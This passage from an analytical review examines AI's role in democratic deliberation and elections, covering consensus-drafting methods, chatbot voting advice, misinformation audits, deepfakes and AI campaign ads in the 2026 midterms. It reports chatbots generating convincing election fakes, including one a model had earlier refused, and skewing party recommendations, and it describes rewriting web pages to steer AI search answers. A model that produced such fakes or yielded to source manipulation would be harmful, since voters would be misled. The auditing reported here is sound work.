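- every member rates the statement they were matched to below *t*.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement covers 20 people. The list fails the test if 20 people would all give some unwritten statement 6 out of 7, while each of them rates their matched statement 5 or lower. If just one of the 20 rates their match at 6, the group no longer has a valid complaint. A group of 19 has no guarantee, but the rule never leaves 20 such people dissatisfied, so if 40 people share the view, at least 21 of them must have a match they rate at 6 or higher.

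The method builds the list one statement at a time. For every possible statement, it finds the 20 people who like it most and notes the lowest rating among them. It picks the statement for which this lowest rating is highest, matches those 20 people to it, and repeats with the remaining 80. If any 20 people complain about the result, all of them were still available when the first of them was matched, so the method could have chosen their preferred statement and given 20 people a match they rate at least 6. It chose a statement at least as good by that measure, so the first person also rates their match at least 6, and the complaint fails.

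The proof assumes that an LLM can find the best statement and predict everyone's ratings perfectly. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) drop this assumption and show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. They also limit the total length of the list and divide the space in proportion to support. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, the majority's view gets nine tenths of the space, because two statements of equal length would mislead readers about the balance of opinion.

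Fish and colleagues tried the original method on abortion policy, condensing the opinions of 100 Americans into five statements. They then matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements in equal groups. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Of the other 16, 15 still felt at least "well" represented, though Lazar and Manuali treat the 16 as a sign of significant divergence.

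### Listening to thousands of people

Summerfield and colleagues suggest that governments could learn what their citizens want by using AI to summarize the opinions of thousands of people. The *Science* study tested only groups of up to five. To include more people, Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 online tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could check the statement at each level, which would be much harder with a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

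AI summaries need checking because they can distort what people said. Lazar and Manuali cite an attempt to use LLMs to summarise public comments sent to a US agency, in which the models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. They also cite evidence that LLMs capture common points better than rare ones, so a summary might miss one brilliant idea or the few people whom a policy would badly hurt. Lazar and Manuali accept that overworked officials make mistakes too, but point out that officials can answer for their errors and that different officials' biases tend to cancel out, while a single model could repeat the same bias in every consultation.

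The review's evidence on accuracy is from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. But better models won't fully solve the problem of rare views. With 1,000 people and five statements, even a perfect list may not represent the views of a group of 199. A government that uses digests would need to look separately for rare but serious objections.

Governments may also struggle to tell whose opinions they are reading. Kelly Born, writing in the Taipei Times, warns that AI-generated comments could flood public consultations. She also reports that a Stanford laboratory is deploying AI moderators in more than 40 countries, and credits tools such as Pol.is with helping to raise approval of Taiwan's government institutions from under 10% to more than 70%. Pol.is lets people post short statements and vote on each other's, then groups the voters by opinion. Taiwan also elected a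 new government in that period, so the software can't explain the whole increase.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation when AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Trying it might change their minds, since participants in the *Science* study often endorsed statements they knew an algorithm had written, but those participants had already signed up. If sceptics decline to join, the group no longer represents the public, even if the system treats participants fairly.

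### Proxies and AI-written laws

AI makes the mediator's work faster, but participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes that people send AI representatives to deliberate for them. Summerfield and colleagues raise the similar possibility of holding an "election" for every decision, with AI agents voting on behalf of the people affected. They say a pilot on allocating food tested this successfully.

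Fish and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind, including a project on food rescue. In these projects, a program learned the preferences of the people affected, predicted what they would think of each option and combined the predictions. The projects used older machine learning and a fixed set of options, so they provide little evidence on whether an LLM could stand in for a citizen on an open-ended political question.

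A model can also predict someone's vote without their consent. The best answer is to let people decide whether to appoint a proxy, see how it votes, overrule it and dismiss it. This deals with consent, at least for people who use those controls, but not with Lazar and Manuali's objection that a proxy keeps its owner's original opinions, while people who meet their opponents sometimes change their minds. They still think the experiment is worth running, since politicians often represent their voters badly too. The Habermas Machine is an example of a safer use of predicted votes, because it uses them only to draw up a shortlist and people vote on the result themselves.

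AI can also draft laws. According to the review, the first law whose whole text came from an LLM was one that the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre adopted in November 2023. Because legislators voted on it, they remain responsible for it, which is clearer than when software makes the decision. The case shows only that a legislature will pass an AI draft, not whether the draft was good. The review also mentions the danger that AI could help people alter a bill's effect by slipping in small changes. Legislators could use the same tools to find these changes, if they have time.

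### Organised publics

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute objects to the whole approach. It argues that democracy depends less on good discussion among randomly chosen individuals than on lasting groups, such as parties, movements and associations, that compete for power and bargain with each other. On this view, people accept a loss because their group will bargain again later, and a temporary assembly gives them no such reason.

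Tessler and colleagues and the essay draw opposite lessons from how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors, scientists, patients and donors' families argued over the new formula for ten years according to the essay, and for twenty according to Tessler and colleagues, who call the delay the only serious limitation of the process. According to the essay, the process worked because the long argument made people with conflicting interests keep dealing with each other until they could accept a compromise.

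The essay's other example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres and childcare providers. It helped pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a one-seat majority in the state Senate. A statement that an AI writes in seconds doesn't create a coalition that will fight for it. No government promised to act on what participants agreed in any of the experiments with AI mediators.

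This is a strong argument against replacing organised politics with AI-run assemblies, but a much weaker one against using them alongside it. The essay accepts that occasional deliberation can supplement political competition, and it calls the Habermas Machine "something genuinely new in the world". Organised politics does little for people who have no organisation, and someone who needs a kidney may not be able to wait ten years. A coalition like ISAIAH, which constantly has to settle differences among its members, might be a good place to try an AI mediator.

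## Audits of chatbots and the record of recent elections

Experiments measure what AI can do under controlled conditions. Audits test the chatbots people already use, and the record of recent elections covers what happened when campaigns, activists and foreign governments used AI on real voters.

### Political leanings

Researchers first tested models for political bias with multiple-choice surveys such as the Political Compass, measuring how likely a model was to produce each answer. Summerfield and colleagues report that models trained only on a large body of text reflected a wide range of views. After certain kinds of post-training, meant to prevent toxic or illegal output, models tended to give libertarian answers, such as support for deregulation, and progressive ones, such as support for civil rights.

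But a multiple-choice survey doesn't let a model give a balanced answer. When people asked ChatGPT about politics in their own words, it typically set out both sides and added that it had no political opinions. Models also readily took on Republican or Democratic views when told to play a character. The surveys therefore found a leaning that appeared when a model had to choose a side, which everyday questions in 2024 seldom required.

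Voters who want advice do get chatbots to choose between parties or candidates. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024) had ChatGPT and Gemini score the party groups in that year's European Parliament elections. The Greens got the highest average recommendation, 7.1, followed by the Socialists with 6.8, while the far-right Identity and Democracy group got 2.8. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a liberal Democrat who asked Claude how she could help keep a Republican out of the run-off for mayor. Claude told her which of two other candidates to vote for.

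In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 requests from invented voters to five models with web search during Japan's February 2026 general election. Each request gave the voter's sex, region and type of area, and asked the model to choose one of eleven parties. Most also included an opinion on one of twelve issues.

The opinions mattered far more than the demographic details. If the voter opposed amending the constitution, the chance that a model would recommend the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Two other left-wing parties held the same position, and voters could also have chosen a larger centre-left party. Four more powerful models showed the same pattern in March. When the voter gave no opinion, however, three of the five original models recommended the conservative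 Liberal Democratic Party 41% to 50% of the time, and the other two refused to choose in more than half of cases, so the pattern isn't a general left-wing bias.

Miyazaki and Hall blame the sources the models could read. The Communist Party keeps its whole website open, including a party newspaper that models often treated as independent journalism, while major Japanese newspapers try to block AI companies' software. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The two Grok models moved furthest towards the Communists even though they cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source. A better test would be to remove the party's pages from the search results and check whether the recommendations changed.

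Zhang and Xiao (2026) come closer to such a test in *VoteGEO-Bench*. They had a model rewrite single web pages in favour of a chosen party or candidate, then gave the rewritten pages to AI search tools. The tools' answers tended to mention the favoured side more, although the count included hostile mentions as well as friendly ones. Campaigns have noticed the opportunity. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," Eric Wilson, who runs a conservative campaign research group, is quoted as saying in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

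The direction of the errors varies by country. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, found that Gemini suggested the far-right AfD to German voters about 1.5 times as often as a standard method of matching voters to parties. It hardly ever suggested the left-wing Die Linke or the BSW, which split from Die Linke. Following Gemini's advice would still have brought most respondents closer to a party's policies. Tech Policy Press reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice after popular ones heavily over-recommended two of 15 parties.

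The German result shows why the advice should be judged on more than its average quality. A voter may reasonably accept a tool that usually improves the match, but the tool could be a serious problem for a small party it almost never mentions, because it makes the same mistake with everyone who asks.

### Facts about voting and false claims

Summerfield and colleagues cite a test in which more than half of leading models' answers to practical questions about voting in the United States were inaccurate. Chatbots now do much better. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton in which chatbots answered most questions about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible, accurately about 92% to 95% of the time. Answers in Spanish were less accurate than those in English or Chinese. The two tests used different questions and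 models, so comparing them doesn't give an exact measure of the improvement.

A Pew survey found that only 8% of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each had asked one question about how to vote, and 5% to 8% of the answers had been wrong, about four to six adults in every thousand would have received a wrong answer. Only some of those errors would result in a lost vote. But many people see AI answers without opening a chatbot. In a survey that Xinhua cites, about 40% of respondents had received election details through an AI summary in a search engine.

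The review's evidence on fact-checking also came from much weaker models. ChatGPT agreed with human raters on about 70% of more than 20,000 news items. It did just as well on events after its training data ended, so it was apparently judging whether claims sounded plausible instead of checking them. In another study, people were as likely to believe and share items ChatGPT had flagged as false as items it had supposedly verified.

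Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, tested six chatbots on false claims about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and similar subjects. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that all six consistently declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed. The chatbots did make smaller mistakes. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker wouldn't rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, though no state requires their presence.

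This result is encouraging, but the task was easier than the one in the earlier study. The claims were among the most familiar falsehoods in American politics, and anyone can find detailed rebuttals. A new rumour on election day would be a harder test. Social media companies would also have to want an AI fact-checker, and The Express Tribune (2026) notes that Meta and X have replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users.

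### Fakes, and the denial of real recordings

The Brennan Center's results for images, audio and video were much worse. Every tool it tested produced convincing fakes, including one of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and an official-looking memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots failed to recognise fakes, including some they had made. When Ahmed and his colleagues repeated the image tests in October, ChatGPT had switched to cartoons. But Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

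These tests show that fakes are easy to make, but not that they change elections. The review's best-known example is a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. Biden won easily through write-in votes, but that doesn't show how many people, if any, stayed home because of the call.

In Pakistan, a fake video showed Imran Khan giving a victory speech from prison. His own party released it after the vote, so it couldn't have won him the election. It is better described as a jailed politician using AI to speak to his supporters than as an attack on him. In Taiwan, a fake video released on election day appeared to show a former rival endorsing a candidate. Both videos received hundreds of thousands of views, but view counts don't measure how many viewers believed the videos or had already voted. Summerfield and colleagues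 found "scant evidence" that fakes like these had affected any result.

Lists of known fakes aren't a reliable guide to all fakes. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, examined 112 fact checks by the charity Full Fact of claims that may have involved AI. Full Fact was unequivocal about AI's involvement in only 33 of them. The researchers judged that 66 of the claims had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 of those cases because too few people believed the claim. But fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are spreading or look dangerous, which makes the sample seem more harmful than fakes as a whole. They also miss fakes that nobody suspects, which may be the most effective ones.

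Fakes can also do damage by making real recordings easier to deny, an effect called the *liar's dividend*. A candidate recorded asking for a bribe can say the recording is AI-generated, and the public, knowing how easy such fakes are to make, has some reason to believe him. Summerfield and colleagues warn that teaching people about deepfakes can make this worse, because they may start to doubt genuine material too.

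The Brennan Center found that current chatbots often accept fakes as authentic, so a chatbot's judgment that the bribery recording is real would be weak evidence.

The liar's dividend is hard to find in election results. People who no longer believe any recording may keep voting for the same party but be less able to punish its leaders for what they do. Surveys could detect a fall in trust, but AI would be only one possible cause. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Larry Norden of the Brennan Center points out that the president and his administration have themselves spread false claims about American elections.

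### Challenges to voter registrations

The review's main example of a threat to election administration is EagleAI, a tool that is supposed to identify fraudulent voter registrations. According to reports that Summerfield and colleagues cite, activists have used it to challenge legitimate registrations on unreliable evidence. At least one county in Georgia approved it for maintaining its voter roll.

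The tool makes challenges quick to file, but officials still have to check them. If activists filed 5,000 challenges ten working days before a deadline, and each took 15 minutes to check, the work would take 1,250 hours, or about 16 officials working full time. Officials who ran out of time might leave eligible people off the roll. The review shows that people use the tool, but doesn't report the most important figure, which is how many eligible voters lost their registration. Generative AI may not matter much here either, since ordinary software can compare lists of names and addresses.

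Election officials could use AI to review challenges faster, but Bode and Groome report that many lack the access, skills or time to use it well. Norden says the federal government has also withdrawn much of the training and free security support it used to give them.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found that campaigns spent only about $50,000 on AI-generated ads in the 2024 US elections. In *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the project reported finding 33 AI ads by May 2026 and at least 164 by early September. By October it had found 220, which had cost more than $137 million. In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, Deck (2026) put final spending at $187 million.

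Even that was less than 3% of all spending on election ads, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The AI figure is probably too low, because the project finds these ads through news reports, disclaimers and staff who spot AI visuals, and many ads give no sign that they used AI. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos didn't disclose their use of AI.

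Republicans were responsible for about 90% of the AI advertising, as a share of the ads according to Deck and of the spending according to Tadepalli. PolitiFact describes one group's ads, in which a lifelike AI version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, proclaimed that Jesus was "a radical feminist". Talarico became one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. He won, so the ads didn't decide the race, but he might have won by more without them. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

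Few voters replied to the text messages that campaigns sent using chatbots, but Tadepalli notes that in one campaign, 10% to 20% of those who did reply stayed engaged for an hour or more. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that a chatbot may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign doesn't endorse.

Foreign governments have also used chatbots, mostly with little success as far as anyone can tell. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's 2024 report, its first on covert influence operations, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some of the operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

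A more recent operation got further than those of 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed quotes a researcher who says that legitimate outlets published some of these stories. Publication doesn't show that readers changed their minds, but it does mean that the failures of 2024 are no longer a reliable guide to what such operations can achieve. OpenAI can only report operations that it detects on its own products, so its reports would not include an operation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

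### What the polling error can tell us

Tadepalli uses the midterm results to argue that AI persuasion had little effect. If AI messages had changed minds, he reasons, voters would have swung late in the campaign towards the Republican side, which sent most of them, and the polls would have missed part of that swing. Republicans would then have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

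The national error was similar. Polls in the last three weeks put Democrats about 9 points ahead, but Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, expected them to win the national House vote by about 14. Democrats also won control of the Senate, with gains in Texas, Ohio, South Carolina and four other states (Stevenson, 2026, *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*).

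But the polls can miss only changes that happen after pollsters finish their interviews. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project had already found more than $137 million of the eventual $187 million in AI advertising. If those ads persuaded people, the final polls could already have included most of the effect, and that part would not have caused any polling error.

Turnout is also a more likely explanation for the error. Morris examined his own surveys and the public polls and concluded that most of the error arose because pollsters had reached a politically representative group of people but misjudged which of them would vote. An error of that size can easily hide a small effect. For example, if late AI ads had moved the margin 0.2 points towards Republicans, the polls would have been wrong by 5 points instead of 5.2.

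Tadepalli's reasoning would also lead to the mistaken conclusion that ordinary political advertising never works. In late October, only a third of the money spent on ads in the Texas Senate race favoured the Democrats, and Talarico still won. But a campaign can gain votes from its ads and lose for other reasons.

In the experiments on persuasion, the largest effects came from conversations, whereas an advertisement gives everyone the same short message. The midterms were therefore mainly a test of a weaker form of persuasion, and the experiments would not be contradicted even if the AI ads had no effect.

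The polls make it unlikely that AI advertising produced a late swing of several points towards Republicans, because the turnout error would have had to be even larger to hide it. We can't compare the 2026 election with a version without AI, but future campaigns could make a partial comparison by randomly choosing which areas receive AI-made or ordinary ads, then comparing the official results. They would need a very large number of areas to detect a shift of a fraction of a point.
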